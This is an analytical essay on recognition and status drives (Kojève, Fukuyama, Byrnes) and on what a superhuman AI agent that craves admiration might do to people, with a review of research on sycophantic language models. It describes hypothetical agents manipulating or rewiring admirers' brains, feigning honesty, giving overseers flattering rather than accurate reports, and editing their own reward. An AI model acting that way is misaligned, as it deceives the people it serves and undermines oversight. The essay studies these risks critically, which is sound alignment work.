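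Liberal democracy satisfies isothymia by giving all citizens the same basic rights. *Life at the End of History* adds that a person with equal standing can also meaningfully recognise others, which offers a way around the lord's problem. An elected president gets her votes from legal equals who could have voted for somebody else, so their support is worth having. Megalothymia is harder to satisfy, because not everyone can be superior. Liberal democracy tames it by giving ambitious people other outlets, such as business, which keep them away from armies and can make everyone else richer.

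Fukuyama doubted that this would be enough. Friedrich Nietzsche had described the "last man", a comfortable creature with no pride and nothing to strive for, and Fukuyama feared that liberal societies would produce many such people. Those who couldn't bear that life would fight against peace and democracy for the sake of fighting. Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama* (2026) traces this worry partly to Hegel, who wrote that heroes are no longer possible within the state.

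His book *Identity* (2018) gives more attention to people who feel that others don't treat them as equals. An article on the kangilee blog summarises its argument that thymos is the seat of identity politics, on the right as well as the left, and is splitting countries into hostile camps. Fukuyama had already warned that the passion for equal recognition might grow as people actually became more equal. The article adds that almost anyone can find some way they are oppressed, and that such complaints are harder to settle than economic ones. It is easier for a government to calculate how much to raise a pension than how much respect would be enough.

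In 2026 Fukuyama told Prospect that the end of history might turn out to be cyclical. People who grow up under liberal government have never experienced a dictatorship, so they experiment with illiberal politics, learn how bad it is and come back. His older explanation was that people rebel because they are bored. History lessons might help people who have forgotten what dictatorship is like, but they wouldn't do much for people who are bored. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in practice, and both compete with explanations based on stagnant wages and inequality, to which Fukuyama gives less weight.

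Fukuyama has also talked about AI, though reluctantly. In *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker asked him whether an AI would need thymos before he would grant it rights. Fukuyama answered that a programmer could make a machine act angry without it feeling any anger, and that nobody knows how to check what goes on inside. He thought the bigger issue was whether people would let machines make life-and-death decisions, and suspected that they would. His doubt about feelings matters more for whether a machine deserves recognition than for how it would behave, since a machine that punishes every insult is dangerous whether or not it feels insulted. When they discussed megalothymia, they considered what ambitious people would do if machines took over their work, but not whether a machine might want people to look up to it.

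### One desire or several?

A common objection to theories of this kind is that there is no single desire for recognition. Neuhouser's own list runs from esteem to love, and people can want one kind of recognition without wanting another. A judge may want the public to respect her office without wanting anyone to love her. Fukuyama stretches the idea further. In the conversation with Walker, he explained the students who camped out on behalf of the Palestinians by their wish to be seen struggling for justice, though they might simply have cared about the Palestinians. He also attributed political interventions by Donald Trump and Elon Musk to megalothymia. If one motive can account for all of these people, it is hard to think of any political behaviour that would count against the theory.

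Fukuyama can reply that he divides the desire in two himself, and that the two kinds should lead to different behavior. A man who wants to be recognized as an equal (isothymia) should stop complaining once he is treated equally, while one who wants to be recognized as superior (megalothymia) should not. But Fukuyama also warns that equality may stimulate the demand for equal recognition. The first man might then keep complaining too, which would make the two desires harder to tell apart.

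The objection matters to the lord's impasse because different kinds of recognition need different audiences. Almost anyone can show a person basic respect, but admiring a proof takes some understanding of mathematics, and a father who wants his daughter's love can't get it from a stranger. The impasse might therefore arise for some kinds of recognition but not others.

### A being with no equals

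Without the fight and the bondsman's labour, the argument has four premises:

1. The being wants recognition for its own sake.
2. Recognition satisfies it only if it comes from someone it considers worthy to give it.
3. It considers only its equals worthy.
4. It has no equals.

It follows that nobody's recognition can satisfy it. A superhuman agent seems an obvious example, but the fourth premise is ambiguous. Kojève's two men don't differ much in strength or intelligence. One was willing to die and the other wasn't, and afterwards the winner refused to regard the loser as a person. This refusal puts the lord in the impasse. A surgeon knows far more medicine than her patient and could easily overpower him while he is under anaesthetic, yet she can still care whether he thinks she treated him well. A being could likewise be stronger than everyone put together and still regard people as persons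 whose judgement counts.

The third premise is false for some kinds of recognition. Fukuyama told Walker that his dog is rather like a child of three or four, and that people like dogs because they are so obviously emotional and happy to see their owners. Most owners value that welcome even though the dog isn't their equal. Esteem differs from affection because it requires some understanding of what is being admired. A pianist won't care whether her dog enjoys her Schubert, but she may well care what an audience thinks, even if none of them can play, because they understand enough to hear that she plays well. Human praise could therefore mean something to a superhuman agent that had ended a famine, but perhaps nothing to one that had proved a theorem nobody could follow.

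Kojève states the second premise but gives no evidence for it. It is somewhat plausible, since most people would rather have a compliment from an expert than from a flatterer. But many rulers have seemed to enjoy cheers from subjects they looked down on. Walker mentions the landed gentry, who could live contentedly without much work because, as masters, they had recognition. They could also get it from one another, which Kojève's story of two men leaves out. Kojève may have described what would satisfy a perfectly consistent person, but whether an innate drive discounts praise from people one despises is a question for psychology. We therefore can't safely assume that a superhuman agent with a copied human drive would find human admiration worthless.

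Even if all four premises hold, the being might give up the desire, raise others to a level where their recognition counts, or seek recognition elsewhere.

The simplest option would be to give up the desire. Kojève's lord can't do this because he has risked his life to be a lord and values nothing more. A superhuman agent would have risked nothing. By Kojève's reasoning, its victory wouldn't even prove that it was more than an animal, since the proof is in risking one's life. An earlier version of Hegel's argument, quoted in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Hegel-by-HyperText Resources*, fits the agent better. In it, two individuals meet whose "power of life is unequal", and one simply has power over the other. An agent that came to rule in this way might have little attachment to being lord. But a desire can persist even when nothing satisfies it. Fukuyama's bored citizens react by picking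 a fight, and a bored superhuman agent might do the same. If the desire did fade, people would no longer have to fear it, but they would also lose whatever protection they had because the agent might want their recognition.

The agent could instead try to raise people to its own level. If it wanted recognition as an equal, this could work, and it would give the agent a reason to keep people free. For example, it could give them the right to refuse its requests. Their agreement would then be worth something, as long as the agent would accept a refusal. If it would cancel the right the first time anyone used it, people would be agreeing for the same reason the bondsman does.

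An agent with megalothymia, the desire to be recognised as superior, would have a harder time, because on the third premise only its equals' recognition counts. Praise from people below it would therefore be worthless to it, but if it raised them to be its equals, they could no longer truthfully call it superior. It could avoid this problem by separating two kinds of rank, as members of a chess club do when they have equal votes but agree on who plays best. It would then have to accept people as equals in some way that mattered to it.

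An agent that wants recognition could also endanger people by trying to make them better judges of it. If it thought they were too stupid or too timid to judge it, it might alter their minds without asking and consider this a favour. Even someone who would like to be cleverer might object to being made cleverer so that a machine could enjoy their admiration.

Finally, the agent could look for recognition elsewhere, perhaps from other artificial agents or from copies of itself. A copy built to admire it would be no better a source of recognition than a bondsman, since the copy's admiration would depend on the agent. Recognition from independent rivals would be more satisfying. The agent might then take no interest in what people thought, but they could still get hurt. In Kojève's example of the enemy's flag, soldiers value the flag only because the other side values it too. Two agents competing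 for each other's respect might similarly fight over a city that neither of them needed, and harm the people living there.

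## Whose opinion and whose rank would count for the agent

An agent that wants another machine's respect may not care what people think of it. So a status-seeking agent's effect on people depends on whose opinion it values as well as how much it wants status. Psychologists use "reference group" both for the people someone measures her standing against and for the people whose esteem she wants, but these can be different people. A tennis champion may judge her success against three rivals she dislikes and want praise from her father, who has never played. If the rivals retired, she would find it harder to tell how good she was, but she would still want his praise.

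### Measuring oneself against the neighbours

The psychologist Leon Festinger argued in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. The encyclopedia entry *Social Comparison Processes* explains that in his theory, people first look for an objective test. If there isn't one, they compare themselves with others, usually people of similar ability. Noba's *Social Comparison* gives the example of professional athletes, who compare themselves with other professionals much more than with amateurs. Festinger also thought that people want their abilities to keep improving, which he called "a unidirectional drive upward".

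Comparing oneself with equals makes sense for any learner, even one without human social drives, because a contest with a predictable result teaches little. A superhuman agent that wanted to know how good it was could compete against other agents or use an objective test, such as whether a bridge it designed stays up. But a bad result would upset it only if its designers had given it something like human feelings about rank.

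People seem to care mostly about their rank among those around them. Bertrand Russell observed that beggars envy more successful beggars, not millionaires. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that workers will give up pay for a higher rank among their coworkers. Suppose one salesman earns his firm $100,000 a year and another earns it $60,000. On Frank's account, the firm might pay them $90,000 and $70,000, because the first gives up some pay to be at the top and the second needs extra pay to accept being at the bottom. Firms might also even out pay because they can't measure each person's work accurately, or to prevent quarrels.

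Anderson, Kraus and colleagues (2011), in *The Local Ladder Effect*, cite a finding that people whose income is high for their county are more satisfied with their lives. They expected respect from people one meets to matter more than income. Their first study covered 80 members of 12 student groups, such as sororities. They measured each student's standing by combining groupmates' ratings, the student's own rating and the number of leadership positions the student had held. Well-being was 0.35 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in standing. The figure for family income relative to the group was 0.02, which could easily be chance.

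They also surveyed 116 business students a month before graduation and again nine months after it, when most had moved to a workplace. The published version, *The Local-Ladder Effect* (2012), cites this survey as part of its evidence that respect predicts well-being. But the students rated their own standing, and a cheerful person may assume that her colleagues respect her.

An experiment with 228 people recruited online avoids that problem. Participants who compared themselves with people whom nobody respected reported higher well-being than those who compared themselves with very respected people. Comparisons of wealth, education and jobs made no such difference. But the exercise was brief, like those in the experiments on feeling powerful that have replicated badly.

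None of these results fully separates the wish for esteem from the wish to outrank others. In the student groups, Anderson and colleagues measured each person's standing relative to the group's average, so a student might have been happy because her friends respected her or because they respected her more than they respected others. The difference matters for an agent's design because only the wish to outrank others is zero-sum. In another survey, of 315 Americans, part of the link between respect and well-being seemed to come from feeling powerful, and part from feeling accepted, which doesn't require outranking anybody.

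### Why a boss's smile counts for more

Byrnes has a theory about whose esteem people want. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he compares his boss with his neighbour. He feels friendly towards both, but dealings with the boss feel more important, so he reacts more strongly to how the boss seems to feel. He proposes that the brain represents this importance by a brief jump in bodily arousal, the alertness that also widens the pupils. For someone we regard as a friend, a simple version is

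reward = stakes × how pleased the other person seems

If the stakes are 5 with the boss and 1 with the neighbour, the boss's smile and frown each count five times as much as the neighbour's.

Byrnes used to think that people want someone's approval in proportion to how much they admire that person. He now thinks it depends on the stakes of the interaction, because he would react strongly to a boss's approval even if he admired the boss only mildly. The two theories often make the same prediction, since rejection by someone we admire is painful, which raises the stakes.

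Byrnes's nine-year-old son craves his parents' admiration and works hard to make them laugh, but he hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who visited regularly and idolised him. Byrnes thinks that thirteen-year-olds similarly copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds because only the older teenagers seem important to them.

Both examples have other explanations. A four-year-old is easy to impress, so the boy learns little from her praise about whether his jokes are good. One could test this explanation by letting her decide who uses the trampoline. If Byrnes is right, her admiration should start to please the boy. If he only values informed praise, he might be nicer to her to get a turn, but he would care no more than before about her opinion of his jokes.

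Teenagers are a harder case for the theory, because a forty-year-old teacher or parent usually has more power over a thirteen-year-old than any seventeen-year-old does. Byrnes can answer that how high the stakes feel is what matters. But then researchers need to measure that feeling separately, or they will be inferring it from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Bodily arousal is one possible measure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teens’ Self-Consciousness Linked With Specific Brain, Physiological Responses* reports research by Leah Somerville and colleagues on how people react to being looked at. Self-conscious emotion and bodily reactions to being evaluated both peaked in adolescence. These findings fit Byrnes's theory, but they don't show that arousal makes people care about an opinion, or that arousal depends on what they could gain or lose.

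A single number for how much each person's opinion counts is probably too simple. According to *Do Best Friends or Popular Peers Shape Teen Behavior?*, a release from Florida Atlantic University, anxiety and loss of interest in school can spread between best friends, while popular students set the standard for appearance and behaviour online. Whose opinion a girl cares about might therefore depend on the subject, with her best friend's mattering for her worries and the popular girls' for her shoes.

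### When people have nothing to offer or threaten

A superhuman agent might have nothing to gain or lose from dealing with people. The formula would then make their smiles and frowns worth nothing to it, even if it didn't dislike them, as with the nine-year-old and his small admirer.

The agent might lose compassion as well as the wish for approval, because in Byrnes's proposed circuit the same arousal signal scales both. He suspects that sociopaths feel little of either because their arousal is low. If he is right, an agent with a faithful copy of the circuit could start with ordinary human sympathy and become something like a sociopath towards people simply because it no longer needed them.

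Caring about someone's opinion could keep the stakes up, since her rejection would then hurt. Suppose the total stakes a are made up of m, the stakes from everything else, plus a fraction c of the total that comes from the caring itself. Then a = m + ca, which gives

a = m/(1 − c)

If c is 0.5, caring doubles the interest that was already there. The total is 2 when m is 1, 0.02 when m is 0.01, and 0 when m is 0. On these assumptions, caring can strengthen an agent's interest in people but can't replace the other reasons for it.

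But those reasons need not be practical. Byrnes thinks that eye contact raises arousal automatically, and that people react to tall strangers partly by instinct. Many people are moved by a crying baby who can do nothing for them. Designers could use similar cues in an agent, or fix the stakes for every human at a set level, however weak humans became. The worrying result therefore depends on copying one feature of a speculative theory, and designers who knew about the problem could change that feature.

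Even if people still mattered to the agent, it might tire of approval that it was sure to get. Byrnes thinks that if a friend admired him whatever he did, he would start to take her for granted and try to impress somebody else. Anderson, however, suggested to Medical Xpress (2012) that being respected may never "get old", whereas lottery winners soon get used to their money, though he offered this as an idea to investigate. An agent with a copied human drive could be content with the same admirers indefinitely if Anderson is right, but might look for a more demanding audience if Byrnes is. That search could be good for people if the agent began to value honest criticism, or bad if it lost interest in them.

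### Who the audience might be

The agent's developers would matter most at first, because they could retrain it or switch it off. It would learn to please perhaps a few hundred people at one company. It might give them accurate reports if they valued those, or good news instead if they wanted it before a meeting with investors. It might also help them against everybody else. Their influence would shrink as the agent grew stronger, unless its designers had fixed how much it valued the developers' approval.

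Wanting the approval of all humanity would make the agent less partial to one company. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes sees some benefits in an agent wanting real people's approval, including respect for democratic fairness. But the effect depends on how the agent adds up opinions. Suppose it counts each person's approval as +1 and each person's disapproval as −1. A plan that 60% of people like and 40% hate scores 0.2 per person, more than a plan that leaves everyone indifferent. The agent would then have a reason to mistreat a minority whenever the majority approved. A circuit like the one behind human social drives would also respond mainly to people the agent noticed, so a celebrity might count for more than a village the agent had never seen.

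Festinger's and Byrnes's theories would both predict that the agent would seek status among other artificial agents. They would be similar enough to be worth comparing itself with, and strong enough for their opinion to have consequences. The effect on people would depend on what the agents admired. Agents that admired one another for curing diseases could be as useful to people as surgeons who want their colleagues' respect. If they admired whoever controlled the most computers, people would be an obstacle, and their complaints would have little effect because the agents would not be seeking their respect.

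An agent could also measure itself against its own past record, as a runner does when she tries to beat her best time. This would bring it no esteem, so it wouldn't need an audience, and nobody else would have to lose. The danger is the upward drive that Festinger described. An agent that wanted every harvest to be larger than the last would keep needing more land. A record with a natural limit is safer. An agent that tried to reduce its surgical errors would have nothing left to beat once it reached zero, though it would have a reason to refuse risky patients.

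Finally, the agent might care about an imagined judge. In Byrnes's dialogue, the optimist says that people can be guided by how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and that they don't try to brainwash the cartoon character, since it doesn't exist. An agent with such a judge could behave well when nobody was watching. But the judge's verdicts would come from the agent's own mind, so the agent might imagine a judge who approved of whatever it had already decided to do. The pessimist points out that some people similarly write stories in which their favourite character compliments them. Tying the judge to a fixed text would help a little, although believers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same scripture.

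The cartoon character is also hard to explain with the theory that approval matters in proportion to the stakes. A believer may think Jesus can decide her eternal fate, but a cartoon character can't do anything to her. Byrnes allows that excitement also counts towards arousal, so a fictional hero might matter because the stories are thrilling. If so, an agent might care about people it found interesting even if it didn't need them.

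### Choosing the audience in advance

Byrnes suggests that programmers could decide whose approval counts. They would have the agent talk to live people and solve problems for them, and would use ordinary video-recognition software to identify the people whose approval should be rewarding. Parents can't choose whose approval matters to their teenagers, who may come to admire terrible people.

An agent that seeks the right person's approval may still seek it dishonestly. Byrnes imagines an agent that wants the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh may approve of honesty, but the agent gets its reward when he expresses approval, whether or not it has been honest. It could therefore learn to seem honest, which Byrnes thinks is easier than learning to be honest, and it might lie and steal to please him.

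The choice of Hugh may not last either. People whose friends disapprove of them often find new friends, and powerful people can surround themselves with flatterers. If only Hugh's approval is rewarding, the agent can't replace him as easily, but it can learn to avoid him, or to stop thinking about him when it does something he would dislike.

After years of learning, the agent may also misjudge whether Hugh approves. Byrnes describes a general dilemma with such signals. If the agent keeps updating its reactions from the signal, it may eventually reach situations where the signal no longer tracks what the designers meant, such as when a convincing video of Hugh sets off the recognition software. If it stops updating, its old reactions may lose their meaning as its understanding changes. For example, if it learned to recognise approval from Hugh's face and voice, and a stroke later left him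 unable to smile or speak, it might conclude that nothing it does pleases him any more.

An agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor could remove Hugh from its reward function. Byrnes accepts that this could undo the designers' choice, but he expects that if one of his plans worked at all, the agent would want to keep the motives it had been given. He adds that he hasn't thought about this very carefully. Gallow's argument that rational agents tend to protect their desires gives him some support. But the argument applies to whatever desires the agent has at the time. If the agent had already learned to care more about other machines than about Hugh, it would have the same reason to protect that preference.

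## What a prestige-seeking agent would do to its admirers

Suppose designers manage to fix whose approval counts, and they choose everybody. A superhuman agent then wants people in general to admire it, and nobody can stop it from treating them however it likes. A hopeful argument predicts that it would treat them well:

1. The agent wants prestige, which people grant freely, for its own sake.
2. Dead people can't admire anyone, and people who praise out of fear or after brainwashing don't do so freely.
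3. So the agent can get what it wants only from living people who could withhold it.
4. The agent therefore has a reason to keep people alive and free, and to impress them.

By one argument, a craving for admiration would make a powerful machine safer, because the machine would have a reason to keep its admirers alive. An agent that wanted only solar cells would have no such reason.

Even if the argument works, it is less reassuring than it seems. Some firefighters have started fires to win admiration for putting them out. An agent could similarly let an epidemic spread for a month before curing it. It might also discourage people from learning medicine, since patients who can do little for themselves are easier to impress. The argument also leaves open how many people the agent would keep. If it cared about how devoted its admirers were on average, it might prefer ten thousand devoted people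 to eight billion lukewarm ones.

### Adoring fans

The pessimist in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* says that an agent that wanted people to admire it would brainwash them into becoming adoring fans, then modify their brains so that they could feel "astronomical, hitherto-impossible levels of adulation". The optimist accepts that the drive for approval produces such wishes, but says it produces others too.

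Byrnes states the argument in one sentence, and the steps given here are a reconstruction. Admiration is a brain state. Impressing people is a slow and unreliable way to produce it, because they are busy, they forget, and they disagree about what is impressive. An agent that understood brains well enough could produce the admiration directly. A human brain can also feel only so much admiration, so an agent that wanted as much as possible would have a reason to raise that limit.

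In both arguments, the agent needs living minds. The arguments differ at the third step of the hopeful one, which depends on the assumption that the agent's drive matches a definition of prestige. A drive responds to some signal, and that signal may not be free and well-founded admiration. For our ancestors, outward praise, real admiration and good reasons for admiration usually occurred together, because nobody could rewire a neighbour's brain. A drive that responded to any one of them would have led to much the same behaviour, so we can't infer from human history which one the drive responds to.

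Byrnes's theory suggests that the drive rewards the feeling of being admired. According to *Social drives 1*, it makes people want, among other things, credit for helping their friends and idols. People can get credit for help they never gave, and nothing in the proposed circuit checks whether the help was real, though designers could try to add a check by editing the circuit.

### Earning admiration or making it

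How a prestige-seeking agent treats its admirers depends heavily on what its drive rewards. In a made-up example, an agent looks after a town of 1,000 people and has three options.

The agent can rebuild the hospital and tell everyone honestly what this cost. Then 600 people admire it, with an average strength of 5 on a scale where 10 is the most an ordinary human brain can feel. It can instead order everyone to praise it, and they all obey without admiring it. Or it can alter their brains, which fails on 20 people but makes the other 980 praise the agent and admire it with a strength of 50.

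| | People who praise the agent | Total admiration felt | Total informed and deserved admiration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the hospital | 600 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Order people to praise it | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Alter people's brains | 980 | 49,000 | 0 |

An agent that wanted people to display admiration would order them to praise it. If it wanted them to feel admiration, it would alter their brains. It would do something admirable, such as rebuilding a hospital, only if it wanted their admiration to be informed and deserved.

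A mixture of these wishes doesn't protect the town much. Suppose the agent values earned admiration fully and unearned admiration at a fraction w of that. Altering brains is better for the agent when

49,000w > 3,000

which is true whenever w is more than about 0.06. If the agent couldn't push feelings past the ordinary maximum of 10, altered brains would supply only 9,800 units, and w would have to be more than about 0.31. So an agent that strongly preferred earned praise might still choose to alter people, because it could make so much more of the other sort.

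Designers might respond by rewarding only informed admiration, but then they need a test for it. Suppose an admirer counts as informed if she can correctly answer ten questions about what the agent has done. The new hospital took water from farms downstream, but none of the questions is about the farms. If the agent leaves the farms out of its announcements, 900 people admire it with a strength of 6, and all of them pass. Its total rises from 3,000 to 5,400 without the agent telling a lie. The designers could add a question about the farms, but the agent could then teach people that the farmers had wasted the water anyway. The altered townspeople would pass too, because they adore the agent and would gladly learn as many answers as the test requires.

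Under a stricter test, a person's admiration would count only if she would have admired the agent, knowing all the facts, before it had any influence on her. That would rule out admiration produced by altering her brain. But a child who grew up under the agent's care has no earlier self free of its influence. For everyone else, somebody has to estimate what the earlier person would have thought, and an agent that made the estimate itself would benefit from overstating her admiration. The test also counts against good teaching, because a good teacher changes what her pupils admire. To allow teaching but not manipulation, the designers would have to distinguish the two, which is the problem the test was meant to solve.

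### Flatterers and popular leaders

No human has ever been able to choose the option in the third row of the table, but powerful people often have to choose between earned praise and mere displays of it. People with little formal control over money or jobs commonly use compliments, favours and agreement to win over those who have it. Even a leader who means to be fair can find it hard to stay objective about someone who praises him.

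Suppose half of a ruler's plans are good. An honest adviser praises 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones, while a flatterer praises everything. If all the advisers are honest, each praises half of the plans, and a plan that one of them praises has a 90% chance of being good. If four in five are flatterers, a randomly chosen adviser praises 90% of the plans, but a plan he praises has only a 54% chance of being good. The ruler hears far more praise and learns almost nothing from it. If he wants to know whether he deserves the praise, he should dismiss the flatterers. Many rulers have kept their flatterers, perhaps because they wanted the displays of admiration, or perhaps because they couldn't tell who was flattering them. A superhuman agent probably could tell, so if it kept flatterers, that would be some evidence that it wanted the displays.

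Leaders who want admiration also flatter their followers. *To lead or to be liked* (Case, Bae and Maner, 2018) reports five experiments, with 1,110 participants, on decisions where the group preferred one option but another would probably have made it more successful. Prestige-oriented leaders chose what they thought was best for the group's performance when they decided in private, but went along with the members' preference when they decided in public. Dominance-oriented leaders did not show this pattern.

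The difference between their public and private choices shows that these leaders could see which option was better but gave way when others could hold the decision against them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dominant Leaders are Bad for Groups. Why Do They Succeed?* says that people who rely on prestige tend to need others' company and fear their disapproval, which may explain why these leaders gave way. The same summary describes dominant leaders as worse in other ways, since they protect their power at the group's expense and, in one experiment, ostracised a talented member.

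These findings apply to an artificial agent only if designers copy the human wish for approval, and even then they cover a narrow case. The leaders took the group's wishes as given and followed them, whereas a superhuman agent could do what it thought best and then change people's wishes to match. That might produce better hospitals than pandering would, but the patients would have no say in them.

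### What training on approval has done so far

According to Byrnes, an agent that wants people's immediate approval becomes a sycophant, because the easiest way to please someone right away is to tell her what she wants to hear. An agent that wants their eventual approval has time to take control and change them. He doubts that teaching an agent to see itself as helpful would stop the sycophancy, because most people don't think it's kind or helpful to keep pressing a badly mistaken friend who wants to drop the subject. An agent with an ordinary idea of helpfulness would drop it too.

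Developers have already seen how training for immediate approval can affect a language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT, with several reward signals at once. In April 2025 it updated one of these models, GPT-4o, and added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

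OpenAI's tests of the update had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions. It later concluded that several changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the shift larger. This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and because it made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed.

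Models kept giving flattering answers after that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models from several companies. (Myra Cheng, who led the work, is a computer scientist, not the psychologist who ran the moon study.) Across several kinds of question, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts whose writers the forum had condemned, and the models sided with the writers 51% of the time. The forum may sometimes misjudge a quarrel, but it probably wasn't wrong about half of the ones on which its members agreed.

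They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made no detectable difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants may have been less willing to apologise because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their perspective less often.

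These are effects of a single conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which most discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. By the end, people with a sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as their friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with a neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. In a separate study, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

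Both teams compared flattering models with less flattering ones, so most of their results can't show whether people would be better off with no AI at all. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared using a chatbot with having none. They gave 1,500 people 30 decision problems, such as how to invest money or how much of it to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported their leaning. The chatbot drew the two sides closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers they surveyed expected it to push people further in the direction they already favoured. On problems with a correct answer, it also made people slightly more accurate. A version instructed to flatter more lost most or all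 of the moderating effect, but it didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot.

So a system can flatter people and still be good for them if it also gives them useful information. Byrnes's optimist similarly says that a sycophantic agent could still be helpful on tasks that people can check. But the chatbot in this experiment gave useful information because its developers had trained it for things besides approval, and an agent whose only social motive was a wish for admiration might have no reason to do the same. The pessimist also doubts that any task people could check would be enough to protect the world from other dangerous machines.

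None of this is evidence that language models want prestige. Developers who reward answers that users like will get more of those answers, whether or not the model wants anything. The model also praises the user, whereas a prestige-seeker would want the user to praise it. The research does show what can happen when a reward depends on a display of approval, such as a click, and that the people giving the approval often can't tell that something has gone wrong. This matters for any plan that relies on admirers to notice when an agent is manipulating them.

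### Do people want only praise they have earned?

One reply to Byrnes is that people do care whether they deserve praise. Adam Smith thought we wish to be worthy of praise as well as to receive it. A novelist who was delighted by her sales would be mortified to learn that her publisher had secretly bought every copy of her book. If designers copied the human drive faithfully, the agent might likewise find little satisfaction in admirers it had manufactured.

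Evidence from users of language models gives this reply a little support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, giving extra weight to immediate thumbs-up clicks led to answers that struck people as inauthentic and left them dissatisfied over time. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed an extra-flattering chatbot less than the ordinary one and thought it less useful. But people may object to clumsy flattery and still enjoy skilful flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people preferred a flattering AI when it wasn't labelled as one. Some people also wear medals they never won or buy followers online, so the wish to deserve praise is either weaker in them or easy to suppress.

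For the reply to hold at superhuman power, the agent would have to dislike unearned praise as such. People often avoid it for other reasons. A man with a fake medal, for example, has to worry about meeting someone from his supposed regiment, but the agent would not have that worry. In the town of 1,000, its dislike would also have to be strong enough to push w below 0.06, or lower still if the agent could make people feel more than 50. It would also have to keep an honest idea of what counts as earned, even though it would gain more admiration each time it loosened that idea.

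### Could it have enough?

The other reply is that a wish for admiration may be satiable, as hunger is. Suppose the agent wants people to feel admiration, earned or not, but its reward stops increasing once total admiration reaches 3,000. Without that ceiling, altering the townspeople was worth 46,000 more than rebuilding the hospital, and only a very strong objection could have outweighed the difference. Now both options reach the ceiling and give the same reward, so a little sympathy for the townspeople, or the trouble of operating on 1,000 brains, would be enough to make the agent choose the hospital.

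Small considerations could also break the tie the other way. People who admire the agent for its hospital might change their minds after a botched operation, whereas people with altered brains never would. An agent worried about losing its 3,000 units could therefore alter the town's brains as a precaution, even if it wanted no more adulation than it already had. So a ceiling protects people only if the agent can also tolerate some risk of losing their good opinion.

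It isn't clear that the human wish to be admired has a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already flatter users about as much as users like, which would fit with there being one. But their more flattering chatbot also gave more one-sided advice, and people may have disliked it for that. In the three-week study, participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI, which doesn't suggest they had had enough. However, three weeks is short, and feeling understood is different from feeling admired. The simulated narcissists kept wanting more because their expectations rose with the praise they received.

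Designers needn't copy this feature of the human drive. They could write a ceiling into the reward function and keep it fixed however much admiration the agent received. They would also have to set it low enough for the agent to reach through honest work. If the ceiling in the example were 10,000, rebuilding the hospital would leave the agent 7,000 short, and it would again have a reason to tamper with the townspeople's brains.

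## Whether pride, shame and norm-following need a status drive

An agent that craved admiration might tamper with its admirers' brains, so designers may prefer to build one without that craving. They would still want it to keep its word, and to be bothered when it didn't. In people, pride, shame and respect for rules usually come with a desire to be well thought of, and theorists disagree about whether these traits could exist without that desire.

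The definitions here leave out status, because defining shame as the pain of losing face would settle the question without teaching us anything. Pride is pleasure at the thought that one has done well, or is the kind of person one wants to be. Shame is displeasure at the thought that one isn't that kind of person. Guilt is displeasure about a particular thing one has done, usually with a wish to put it right. Norm-following is keeping to a shared rule of conduct, for whatever reason.

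Suppose a woman finds a wallet on an empty beach and posts it back to its owner anonymously. She may feel proud of this for years without telling anyone. Other people's opinions may still explain why returning wallets makes her feel good, even though nobody knows she returned this one.

### Status first

Byrnes associates Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson with the theory that people mostly pursue prestige and hide this from themselves. On this theory, a woman who returns a wallet does so because honest people enjoy a good reputation. She sincerely believes she has nobler reasons, because sincere people are more convincing.

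The appeal to self-deception makes this theory hard to test. It can explain both boasting about good deeds and keeping quiet about them as ways of seeking prestige, since people admire modesty. Byrnes also thinks a dedicated instinct for self-deception, which evolutionary psychologists often propose, is implausible given how the brain works.

Byrnes also disagrees with the status theory about timing. Suppose you enjoy bringing Zoe good news. On the status theory, you enjoy it because she will think more highly of you afterwards. Byrnes thinks you enjoy it because she is pleased with you at that moment, and her higher opinion later is a by-product. He calls this a minor dispute, since both theories predict much the same behaviour in people. It could matter more in a superhuman agent, because one that cared about its future standing would have a reason to plan years ahead for it, while one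 that wanted Zoe to be pleased now might make up good news.

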